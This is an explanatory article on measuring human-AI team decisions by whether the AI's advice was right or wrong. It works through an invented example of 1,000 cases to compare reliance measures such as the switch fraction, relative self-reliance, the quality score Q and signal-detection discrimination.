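# Splitting human-AI team performance by whether the AI's advice was right or wrong

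## What does it mean to split team performance by whether the advice was right?

Splitting team performance by whether the advice was right means measuring how an AI's advice affects people's decisions separately for cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may read a scan that software has already marked, or a loan officer may see a predicted risk of default, but the person makes the final decision. Researchers often judge such an arrangement by a single number, the change in the share of decisions that are right. That number combines the mistakes people correct when the advice is right with the mistakes they make by following wrong advice when they would have been right alone.

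### The setting and the basic quantities

A person faces a question that has a right answer, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. An AI system offers *advice*, which may be an answer, a prediction or a recommendation. The person then makes the final decision and can follow or override the advice.

Whether the person answers before seeing the advice affects what researchers can measure later. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish a sequential set-up, in which the person gives a first answer, sees the advice and may revise, from a concurrent one, in which the case and the advice arrive together. They point out that in many real decisions the person gives no separate answer before seeing the AI's advice. Laboratory experiments usually do collect a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in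 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used a sequential set-up.

*Unaided accuracy* is the share of cases a person gets right without advice, and *aided accuracy* is the share they get right with it. The *average uplift* is aided minus unaided accuracy over all cases. Splitting it means sorting the cases by whether the AI's advice is right, which requires the AI's answer to every case, including those that people decided alone. The *gain from right advice*, b, is aided minus unaided accuracy on the cases where the advice is right. The *harm from wrong advice*, h, is unaided minus aided accuracy on the cases where it is wrong. The *advice accuracy*, p, is the share of all cases where the advice is right.

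Take a running example of 1,000 invented cases.

| | Cases | Right without advice | Right with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 800 | 560 (70%) | 640 (80%) | b = 10 points |
| Advice wrong | 200 | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) | h = 15 points |
| All cases | 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 730 (73%) | uplift = 5 points |

The bottom row follows from the other two. Write u for unaided and a for aided accuracy, with a subscript R or W for right or wrong advice:

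unaided accuracy = p·u_R + (1 − p)·u_W

aided accuracy = p·a_R + (1 − p)·a_W

Subtract the upper line from the lower one, and put b for a_R − u_R and h for u_W − a_W:

**average uplift = p·b − (1 − p)·h**

In the example this is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 8 − 3 = 5 points. Wrong advice does more damage per case than right advice does good, yet the average rises, because right advice is four times as common. (With the same b and h, the two would cancel if the advice were right on h / (b + h) of cases, here 60%.)

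The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of cases with known answers. But it does not guarantee that b and h stay the same when the AI gets better or worse, because people adjust to the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which participants followed a highly skilled AI too readily and a less skilled one not readily enough.

### Eight outcomes, and what the advice changed

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis list them as rows of a table. The version below adds case counts from the simplest form of the running example, where people only change their answers towards the advice.

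| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Person and AI agreed and were right | 560 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Person dropped a right answer that the AI shared | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Advice rescued the decision | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Person kept a wrong answer against right advice | 160 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Person kept a right answer against wrong advice | 90 |
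| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Advice spoiled the decision | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Person abandoned a wrong answer despite wrong advice | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Person and AI were both wrong | 80 |

Only a change of answer can move the score. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, use this to write the average uplift in a second way. A decision that is right with the aid was either right without it too, or rescued. A decision that is right without the aid either stays right with it, or the advice spoils it. The decisions that are right both ways appear on each side and drop out of the subtraction:

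average uplift = share of decisions rescued − share of decisions spoiled

In the example, 8% − 3% = 5%. The 8 points are the p·b term in the first identity, and the 3 points are the (1 − p)·h term.

In real data, each term is a net figure. Some people abandon a right answer even though the advice agrees with it, and some reconsider after wrong advice and reach the right answer. A net gain of 80 cases could therefore be 80 rescues, or 100 rescues and 20 spoiled decisions. People are also inconsistent from one day to the next, so an experiment that compares two separate sessions will count some rescues and some spoiled decisions that the advice didn't cause. These chance changes inflate both counts but tend to cancel in the difference between them.

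The table also separates following wrong advice from being worse off because of it. People in the example end up wrong on 110 of the 200 cases with wrong advice. If the task has only two possible answers, all 110 count as *over-reliance*, the usual term for accepting wrong advice. But on 80 of them the person was already wrong, and the advice changed nothing. *Under-reliance*, the rejection of right advice, covers the 160 cases where the person stuck to a mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is stricter and holds that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree.

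### One average, many splits

The same five-point gain, to 73%, could come from 80 rescues and 30 spoiled decisions or from 50 rescues and no spoiled decisions. The difference might matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank, particularly if the 30 spoiled decisions affected the same sort of patient or customer.

Schoeffer and colleagues construct a more extreme pair of cases. In both, an AI gives right advice on 70 of 100 decisions, and its explanations raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one kind of explanation, people follow the advice 30 times, always when it is right, so they catch all 30 of the AI's errors but also reject 40 right answers. With the other kind, they follow the advice 90 times, accepting all 30 errors and rejecting only 10 right answers. The two explanations would be rated equally good on accuracy alone.

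Counting how often people follow the advice also does not show whether they follow it when it is right. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions, and a person follows its advice on seven of the ten. The person's final accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they follow.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Average uplift compares the team with the person alone. The other natural comparison is with the AI alone. In the running example, the team gets 73% right, which is better than the person's 68% but seven points below the AI's 80%.

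*Complementarity* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) require the team's loss to be lower than both the person's and the AI's. If loss is measured by error rate, the team in the example doesn't meet this condition, because its error rate of 27% is lower than the person's 32% but higher than the AI's 20%. Ferrario and colleagues note that a team can meet the condition and still perform badly, since a very unskilled person and a very inaccurate AI only have to do slightly better together than either does alone.

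Papers differ on what the team must outperform. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the final decisions be better than those the AI makes alone. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses *human augmentation* for a team that outperforms the person alone and *human-AI synergy* for one that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

Experiments usually show the same pattern as the example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two partners. Their 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. The comparison with the better partner uses only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. Results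 also differ widely between studies, and some of the tasks involve creating something with the AI, so the averages are a rough guide to how people perform when they take advice on a decision.

The outcome table shows how a team's score can fall between the scores its members would get alone. The AI alone gets 800 answers right. The person adds 90 by overriding wrong advice and loses 160 by overriding right advice, which leaves the team with 730. To beat the AI while still correcting 90 of its errors, the person would have to override fewer than 90 of the 800 right recommendations, or about 11%, rather than the 160 (20%) in the example.

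Real participants have been no more selective. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials, in which an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. With one interface, participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time, which works out to about 62% correct decisions. With another, they followed right advice more often (77.4%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%), for about 67% correct. The second group scored higher because it accepted more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, and both groups would have scored 75% by accepting all of it.

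### Why skilled people have less to gain and more to lose

The person's own skill limits both the gain, b, and the harm, h. Right advice can help only when the person would have decided wrongly alone, so b cannot exceed the person's unaided error rate on cases where the advice is right, which is 30 points in the example. Wrong advice can do harm only when the person would have decided correctly alone, so h cannot exceed their unaided accuracy on cases where the advice is wrong, here 60 points.

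How much of that room people use depends on their behaviour. In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta express the gain as a weight on correct advice times the person's error rate, and the harm as a weight on incorrect advice times the person's accuracy. The people in the running example accept right advice on 80 of the 240 cases they had wrong, so the weight on correct advice is one third. They accept wrong advice on 30 of the 120 cases they had right, so the weight on incorrect advice is one quarter. The gain is therefore one third of 30 points, or 10 points, and the harm is one quarter of 60 points, or 15 points.

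The result changes if the same AI advises someone who responds to advice in exactly the same way but gets 90% right unaided in both piles. The gain from right advice shrinks to one third of 10 points, about 3.3, and the harm from wrong advice grows to one quarter of 90 points, or 22.5. The average uplift becomes 0.8 × 3.3 − 0.2 × 22.5, a loss of nearly two points.

An expert may be harder to mislead, which would lower the weight on wrong advice and offset some of this. But experts are not always harder to mislead. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe a study of spelling and grammar checkers in which the software's failures to flag a mistake were more likely to harm the performance of skilled users than of less skilled users.

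The maximum gain also depends on which cases the AI gets right. A tool that is right only on cases its users would have got right without it cannot correct any of their errors, however accurate it is. Alberdi and colleagues call this the question of diversity between the tool and its users. It is one reason the AI's accuracy alone predicts so little about the team's accuracy.

### From cockpits to mammograms to AI experiments

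The idea that an aid can help on average and still cause errors of its own is older than modern AI. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators studied automated aids in aviation and described what they called *automation bias*. Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*). It produces *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite other evidence.

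One of their experiments allows a real version of the split. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes 80 students who flew a simple flight simulation and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right on 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave a false instruction on six. The students knew the aid was fallible and their gauges were always accurate. The first and last rows below are the average scores in the report, and the middle row follows by subtraction.

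| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Aid silent or wrong (12) | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All (100) | 83.68 | 88.67 |

An alarm's silence amounts to advice that nothing needs doing, so the middle row counts as wrong advice. The gain from right advice is then 12.7 points and the harm from wrong advice is 51.6 points. Weighted by how often each occurred, they produce the five-point uplift (0.88 × 12.7 − 0.12 × 51.6). Unaided students made almost no mistakes on the twelve events with wrong advice, so their performance there had a lot of room to fall. With the aid, they missed on average 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 without it, and followed 3.92 of the six false instructions.

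The same data can support opposite conclusions about whether an aid helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported in the abstract of their journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided group did better over all 100 events.

Professionals also followed wrong advice. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had been reminded beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

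Medical researchers took up the question with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and has been on the market since 1998. Alberdi and colleagues applied the two aviation errors to screening. A reader who fails to recall a patient because the software left the cancer unmarked makes an omission error, and one who recalls a healthy patient because of a false mark makes a commission error. A British trial with 50 readers found that the software had no significant effect on average, but a later reanalysis of the data found that the software helped some readers and hindered others.

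Experiments on AI advice have the same problem, and they also compare the team with the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) criticized earlier studies of AI explanations for using systems far more accurate than the people they advised. It proposed aiming instead for complementary performance, in which the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. In its own experiments, with 1,626 users on three tasks, teams achieved this in every condition where people worked with the AI, but explanations did not improve performance significantly more than showing only the AI's confidence. Studies still don't consistently report results for right and wrong advice separately. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 13 measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and only eight measured how often they rejected right advice.

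## Which measures describe how people respond to right and wrong advice?

Researchers use many measures of how people respond to AI advice, and the same behaviour can score well on one and badly on another. All of them can be calculated from the 1,000 cases in the running example, which makes them easier to compare. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each case has only two possible answers and that people change their answer only when the advice disagrees with it.

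On 640 of the cases, the person's first answer matches the advice (both are right on 560 and both are wrong on 80), so the advice changes nothing. Its whole effect comes from the other 360:

| | Switched to the advice | Kept the first answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right, person wrong | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Advice wrong, person right | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| All disagreements | 110 | 250 | 360 |

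### Agreement fraction and switch fraction

The simplest measures count how often people go along with the AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment on logical reasoning questions, define two of them:

**agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions** = 750 / 1,000 = 75%

**switch fraction = switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements** = 110 / 360 = 31%

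The advice did not cause most of the agreement fraction here, since 640 of the 750 matches existed before the person saw it. If a person and an AI are each right on 95% of cases, they must agree on at least 90% of them, even if the person never looks at the advice.

The switch fraction removes these coincidences by counting only disagreements. However, it treats a switch that corrects a mistake the same as one that causes a mistake. In the example, the team would have got 79% of cases right if all 110 switches had been to right advice, and 57% if all had been to wrong advice. The agreement fraction and the switch fraction would be the same in both cases.

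He and colleagues also report accuracy on the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the example, this is 170 of 360, or 47%, which is lower than the 67% people would get by always following the AI. But the figure doesn't show which mistakes people made. They would score 47% if they accepted all 120 wrong recommendations and 170 of the 240 right ones, or if they accepted no wrong recommendations and only 50 right ones.

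### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this by reporting two numbers, one for each row of the disagreement table:

**relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the advice was right and the first answer wrong** = 80 / 240 = 33%

**relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong** = 90 / 120 = 75%

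Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. They have to be read together because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

A high score on one of these measures can therefore be misleading. The people in the example keep 75% of their right answers when the AI wrongly contradicts them, but they also keep 67% of their wrong answers when it rightly contradicts them. They mostly don't change their minds, though the 75% alone would suggest good judgement. The same caution applies to Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, where the group without explanations kept 72% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

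Relative AI reliance is the same as the weight Fügener and colleagues use for correct advice, and their weight for incorrect advice is one minus relative self-reliance. You can't tell from these two scores whether advice helps on average unless you also know the unaided accuracies that go with them. The person described earlier who gets 90% right alone has the same two scores as the people in the example, but loses almost two percentage points of accuracy by taking advice.

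The pair also leaves out every case where the first answer and the advice agree, which is four of the eight possible outcomes and 640 of the 1,000 cases. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. And if the person abandons an answer that the AI shares, it is doubtful that the result has anything to do with reliance. The pair therefore misses any effect of the AI's agreement. For example, a doctor who would have rechecked a wrong diagnosis might not bother once the AI confirms it.

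Schemmer and colleagues keep the term *appropriate reliance* for something more demanding than a good score on either measure, namely complementarity. They express this as a condition on the disagreements. The right answers that people defend must outnumber the right recommendations that they reject:

relative self-reliance × 120 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 240

In the example, the condition fails because 90 is not greater than 160. This inequality covers only the comparison with the AI, not the one with the person.

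Both measures require a first answer from the person. Schemmer and colleagues accept that asking for one changes the task, since people may think harder about the case or become attached to that answer, and they describe the result as an approximation of real behaviour. The number of usable cases can also be very small. In a study by He and colleagues, each participant answered questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two of them. A participant's relative self-reliance in one batch is therefore based on two cases at most, and it cannot be calculated if the participant's first answers to both were wrong.

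### More than two options, and answers that are numbers

When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas exclude these cases, but Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) include them in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which tested how people use a language model's advice on five-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance, and they credit people with self-reliance for keeping a wrong answer when the advice is also wrong. The two papers' figures for relative self-reliance are therefore not directly comparable.

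Bo and colleagues also combine the pair into a single *appropriate reliance ratio*, the rate of accepting right advice divided by the rate of accepting wrong advice. A value of 1 means that people accept both equally often, as they would if they chose at random. The ratio in the example is 33% / 25%, or 1.33. But the ratio doesn't reflect how much advice people accept. Someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice also scores 1.33, but over the same disagreements this person would gain 12 points of accuracy rather than five.

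For numerical answers, "right" and "wrong" become matters of degree. In another of Bo and colleagues' tasks, people looked at photographs of a glass jar and estimated how many beans it held. Advice that is much too low can still improve an estimate that is even lower, so whether the advice is good depends on what the person said first. Researchers usually measure the response by the *weight of advice*:

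**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Someone who guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the person kept their original guess, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice.

Researchers have to choose a cut-off to turn this into a yes-or-no measure of reliance, and their choice greatly affects the measured rate of reliance. Bo and colleagues found that people relied on the advice in 80% of trials if any noticeable movement counted, in 61% if they had to move more than halfway, and in 33% if they had to adopt it almost completely. The measure also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. One participant changed their estimate from 600 to 4,480 after seeing advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69. Bo and colleagues dropped such outliers from that part of their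 analysis.

### Adherence and overriding

When people see the case and the advice together, there is no first answer to compare with. Schoeffer and colleagues designed their framework for this situation. They look only at whether the advice was right and whether the final decision followed it, which gives four shares of all decisions:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | Correct adherence: 64% | Wrong adherence: 11% | 75% |
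| Person overrides the advice | Wrong overriding: 16% | Correct overriding: 9% | 25% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The top row adds up to the agreement fraction, which Schoeffer and colleagues call *adherence*. The first column adds up to the AI's accuracy. The diagonal adds up to the team's accuracy, which is 64% (correct adherence) + 9% (correct overriding) = 73%.

Because these totals are linked, anyone can recover all four shares from three averages that papers often report. With two possible answers:

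correct adherence = (AI accuracy + adherence + final accuracy − 100%) / 2

In the example this is (80 + 75 + 73 − 100) / 2 = 64%, and the other three shares follow by subtraction. Schoeffer and colleagues use the method to reanalyse an experiment that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. In one condition, the AI was right in about 67% of cases, people followed it in 86%, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. Solving for the four shares shows that people overrode right advice in 10% of cases and wrong advice in 4%, so harmful overrides were more than twice as common as helpful ones.

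The four shares describe final decisions, not the influence of the advice. Correct adherence in the example is 64%, but 56 of those 64 percentage points are cases that the person would have got right alone. To estimate the advice's influence, an experiment can also give the same cases to people without advice and calculate the four shares for them.

### How much people rely, and how well

Schoeffer and colleagues use these shares to separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. The quantity is adherence, which is 75% in the example, while the quality depends on which recommendations the person overrides.

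Suppose a person overrides 250 of the 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. At best, they override all 200 wrong ones and 50 right ones, and get 95% of the cases right. At worst, all 250 overrides are of right advice, and they get 55% right. Schoeffer and colleagues' quality score, Q, is the team's position within this range:

**Q = (final accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) ÷ (highest possible accuracy − lowest possible accuracy)**

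In the example, Q is (73 − 55) / (95 − 55) = 0.45. A person who overrode 250 recommendations at random would get 65% right on average, because they would follow 600 right recommendations and override 50 wrong ones. The team's 73% is eight percentage points higher.

Q is harder to interpret than it looks because the score for random choice changes with adherence. With the same AI, it is (65 − 55) / 40, or 0.25, at 75% adherence and 0.5 at 50% adherence. A Q of 0.45 is therefore well above chance for the people in the example but would be below chance for people who followed the advice half the time.

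This also affects comparisons between studies, which is what Schoeffer and colleagues recommend Q for. They report a Q of 0.29 in the condition of Liu's experiment described above and 0.53 in the baseline condition of their own 2024 experiment. Overriding advice at random, with the same adherence, would score about 0.33 in Liu's experiment and 0.43 in the 2024 one. People in the 2024 experiment still did better, but roughly 0.10 of the 0.24 difference comes from the scale.

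Q also fails to separate the ability to judge advice from knowledge of the cases. People who know the answers will count as overriding wrong advice even if they never considered it. If the people in the example never saw the advice, their answers would match it 64% of the time and be right 68% of the time, which gives a Q of 0.60. Seeing the advice raises their accuracy by five points but lowers Q to 0.45.

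Because they distinguish quantity from quality, Schoeffer and colleagues also use *over-reliance* in an unusual way. They apply it to overall behaviour, so people over-rely if they follow the AI more often than it is right and under-rely if they follow it less often. The people in the example follow an 80% accurate AI 75% of the time, so they under-rely, even though they also accept 110 wrong recommendations. Too little adherence rules out complementarity. If the AI is right 80% of the time, anyone who follows it on fewer than 60% of cases will do worse than the AI alone.

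A person can beat the AI by chance, without good judgement, at least in a small study. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows it on seven of the ten, chosen at random, the person beats the AI about 18% of the time.

### Advice-taking as signal detection

A measure of judgement should ideally stay the same when people simply become more willing to accept advice. Signal detection theory offers one such measure. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people pick out a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise.

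The idea is that every piece of conflicting advice leaves the person with some impression of how credible it is. Right advice tends to seem more credible than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The person accepts the advice if the impression is strong enough to pass a personal threshold. Two rates describe the result:

- The *hit rate* is the share of right advice that the person accepts.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts.

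Berger and colleagues calculate both only from cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. The hit rate is then the same as relative AI reliance (33%), and the false-alarm rate is one minus relative self-reliance (25%). What the theory adds is a way of converting these rates into separate measures of ability and willingness:

**discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

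The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, one third becomes −0.43 and one quarter becomes −0.67. So in the example:

d′ = −0.43 − (−0.67) = 0.24

c = −½ × (−0.43 − 0.67) = 0.55

Discrimination is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on a person. Zero means the person cannot tell them apart. The value of 0.24 in the example is very low. If these people received one right and one wrong recommendation that both contradicted their first answers, they would find the right one more credible only about 57% of the time. Their positive response bias means they tend to reject advice whether it is right or wrong, while a negative value would mean they tend to accept it.

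Separating discrimination from bias lets us estimate how much each limits the team's accuracy. If the people in the example kept their poor discrimination but had no bias (c = 0), they would accept about 55% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice, and their accuracy would rise from 73% to about 76%. If they kept their bias but had much better discrimination (d′ = 1), they would reach about 78%. Either change alone would leave them below the AI's 80%. With discrimination as low as 0.24, they would do best by accepting virtually all advice, because the AI is right in two thirds of the disagreements. Berger and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of advised people in the ten datasets they analyse to both weak discrimination and reluctance to accept advice.

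The value of d′ depends on which cases a study includes, so it is important to check which ones it used. Over all cases, the people in the example follow 80% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice. The same formula then gives a d′ of 0.72, three times as high as for disagreements alone. As with Q, most of that 0.72 reflects what people already knew about the cases.

Berger and colleagues' formulas also rely on the assumption that right and wrong advice produce equally varied impressions. If that is false, d′ can change when people merely become more willing to accept advice, even though it is meant to be unaffected by that willingness. Also, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers cannot calculate d′ directly for someone who never accepted wrong advice. This is likely to be common when each participant sees only a few AI errors. Averaging the rates over many people first, as Berger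 and colleagues do for each dataset, reduces this problem.

### From discrimination to accuracy

Berger and colleagues then use the two rates to predict how accurate an advised person will be. Write u for the person's unaided accuracy, p for the advice accuracy, HR for the hit rate and FAR for the false-alarm rate:

**aided accuracy = u·p + u·(1 − p)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − u)·p·HR**

Each term in the formula represents one way of ending up with the right answer. The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual counts in the running example.

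| How the decision comes out right | Term | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI are both right | u·p | 54.4% | 56% |
| Person is right, AI is wrong, person rejects the advice | u·(1 − p)·(1 − FAR) | 10.2% | 9% |
| Person is wrong, AI is right, person accepts the advice | (1 − u)·p·HR | 8.5% | 8% |
| Total | | 73.1% | 73% |

Berger and colleagues include no term for cases where the person and the AI are both wrong, because they assume that people don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them.

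The last two columns differ slightly because the formula also assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. It therefore uses the same unaided accuracy (68%) whether the advice is right or wrong. In the example, cases that are hard for the AI are slightly harder for people too, so their unaided accuracy is 70% where the advice is right but only 60% where it is wrong.

The formula's total is close to correct here, but its split between gain and harm is much less reliable. It gives a gain from right advice of 10.7 points and a harm from wrong advice of 17 points, while the true values are 10 and 15. The discrepancy grows if people and the AI share more of their mistakes. Suppose people get 80% right where the advice is right and only 20% where it is wrong, which still averages 68%. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the true harm from wrong advice would be only five points,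 because people would have few right answers to lose, but the formula would still give 17. Its prediction for overall accuracy would be off by less than one point, so an accurate overall prediction is no evidence that the gain and harm are correct.

### Competing definitions

Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on which of these measures to use. They sort the 22 studies in their review into three groups by the definition of appropriate reliance each one uses. Ten take a *traditional* view, judging reliance only by whether the final decision follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues in considering the person's first answer and excluding cases where that answer agrees with the AI. The remaining two take a *dominance* view, proposed by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, and use all eight outcomes to judge whether the technology's influence was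 beneficial or detrimental.

The same event can have very different names under the three views. When a person is wrong, receives right advice and switches to it, this is appropriate reliance on the traditional view, correct AI reliance for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view.

Even studies that use the same word may divide by different totals. These are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance in the running example under four definitions:

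| Definition | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision follows wrong advice, or rejects right advice, as a share of all such advice (traditional) | 110 / 200 = 55% | 160 / 800 = 20% |
| The same, but only where the first answer and the advice disagreed (Schemmer and colleagues) | 30 / 120 = 25% | 160 / 240 = 67% |
| Errors of each kind as a share of all disagreements (appendix to Raees and Papangelis) | 30 / 360 = 8% | 160 / 360 = 44% |
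| Adherence compared with the AI's accuracy (Schoeffer and colleagues) | None | 5 points |

These people's main problem is accepting too much wrong advice under the traditional definition, but rejecting too much right advice under the other three. A designer who read only one of these results might try to fix the wrong problem. All four definitions also depend on how the case turned out, and some decision theorists reject judging decisions by their outcomes.

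Most of the reviewed studies report several measures. Sixteen give the accuracy of final decisions, ten give relative AI reliance, nine give relative self-reliance, and eight each give the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis call for standard definitions, but the formulas in their appendix are unreliable. The one for relative self-reliance has the same expression in the numerator and denominator, so it always equals 1, and the one for weight of advice is inverted. He et al. give usable formulas for the agreement fraction, the switch fraction, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

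Nearly all of these measures also need a known right answer. As Raees and Papangelis point out, the output of generative AI often doesn't have one. A letter, for example, may have many acceptable drafts, and a person can accept some parts of a draft and rewrite others.

### What each measure can and cannot reveal

| Measure | Value in the example | What it reveals | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
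| Agreement fraction (adherence) | 75% | How often final decisions match the advice | Whether the advice was right or had any influence |
| Switch fraction | 31% | How often people give way when the AI disagrees | Whether they give way to right or wrong advice |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 47% | How well people settle conflicts with the AI overall | Whether they accept too much advice or too little |
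| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | 33% and 75% | How people treat right and wrong advice that contradicts them | How often such conflicts occur, and any effect of the AI's agreement |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | Whether people accept right advice more readily than wrong advice | How much advice they accept |
| Correct and wrong adherence, correct and wrong overriding | 64%, 11%, 9% and 16% | How right and wrong final decisions arise, without needing a first answer | What people would have decided alone |
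| Quality of reliance, Q | 0.45 | How close accuracy is to the best possible at that level of adherence | Whether people can judge advice or simply know the cases |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.24 | How well people tell right from wrong advice when it contradicts them | How many decisions this affects |
| Response bias, c | 0.55 | How reluctant people are to accept advice in general | Whether the AI is accurate enough to deserve more acceptance |
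| Gain from right advice and harm from wrong advice, b and h | 10 and 15 points | How much the advice changes accuracy when it is right and when it is wrong | How far the person's own skill, or their response to advice, explains the change |

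## Is following wrong advice always a mistake?

A person who accepts wrong advice usually can't tell that it is wrong, but the common definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance classify each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Critics object that this judges people by facts they could not have known. They would rather judge whether following the AI was the better choice given what the person knew at the time.

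### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call the common approach *outcome-graded reliance*. They object that nobody can know whether advice was right until after the outcome, and ask whether it was "inappropriate" to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky.

They also object that the same behaviour in the same situation can receive opposite grades. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but only one does. A loan officer who follows the advice both times is graded as relying appropriately in one case and over-relying in the other.

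Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, under which following the AI is appropriate whenever it is expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should follow the AI. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, following it was still appropriate under strategy grading but counts as over-reliance under outcome grading.

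A perfect outcome grade is also a poor measure of how good the decisions are. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let them both recognise every right answer, so they accept those and otherwise decide for themselves. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but Avery's final accuracy is 82% (80% alone) and Blake's is only 55% (50% alone).

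Whether a person should expect the AI to do better depends on what they know. Someone who knows only their own and the AI's past accuracy can do no better than always follow whichever has been more accurate, so they can't outperform it. Someone who also knows details of the case may do better. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it often fails there. The advice itself can also help. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive results and check only the negative ones.

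People also need to know their own accuracy, and many don't. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and only about 42% estimated their own performance correctly. Anyone grading a person's strategy therefore has to specify whether "expected" refers to what the person believes or to how often the person and the AI are actually right.

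### The contradiction in the running example

In the running example, the AI is right in 240 of the 360 disagreements, so someone with no other information should follow it every time. The table compares this strategy with what the people in the example did.

| | What people did | Always follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions among the 360 disagreements | 170 | 240 |
| Right decisions among all 1,000 cases | 730 | 800 |
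| Right answers abandoned for wrong advice (over-reliance) | 30 | 120 |
| Wrong answers kept against right advice (under-reliance) | 160 | 0 |

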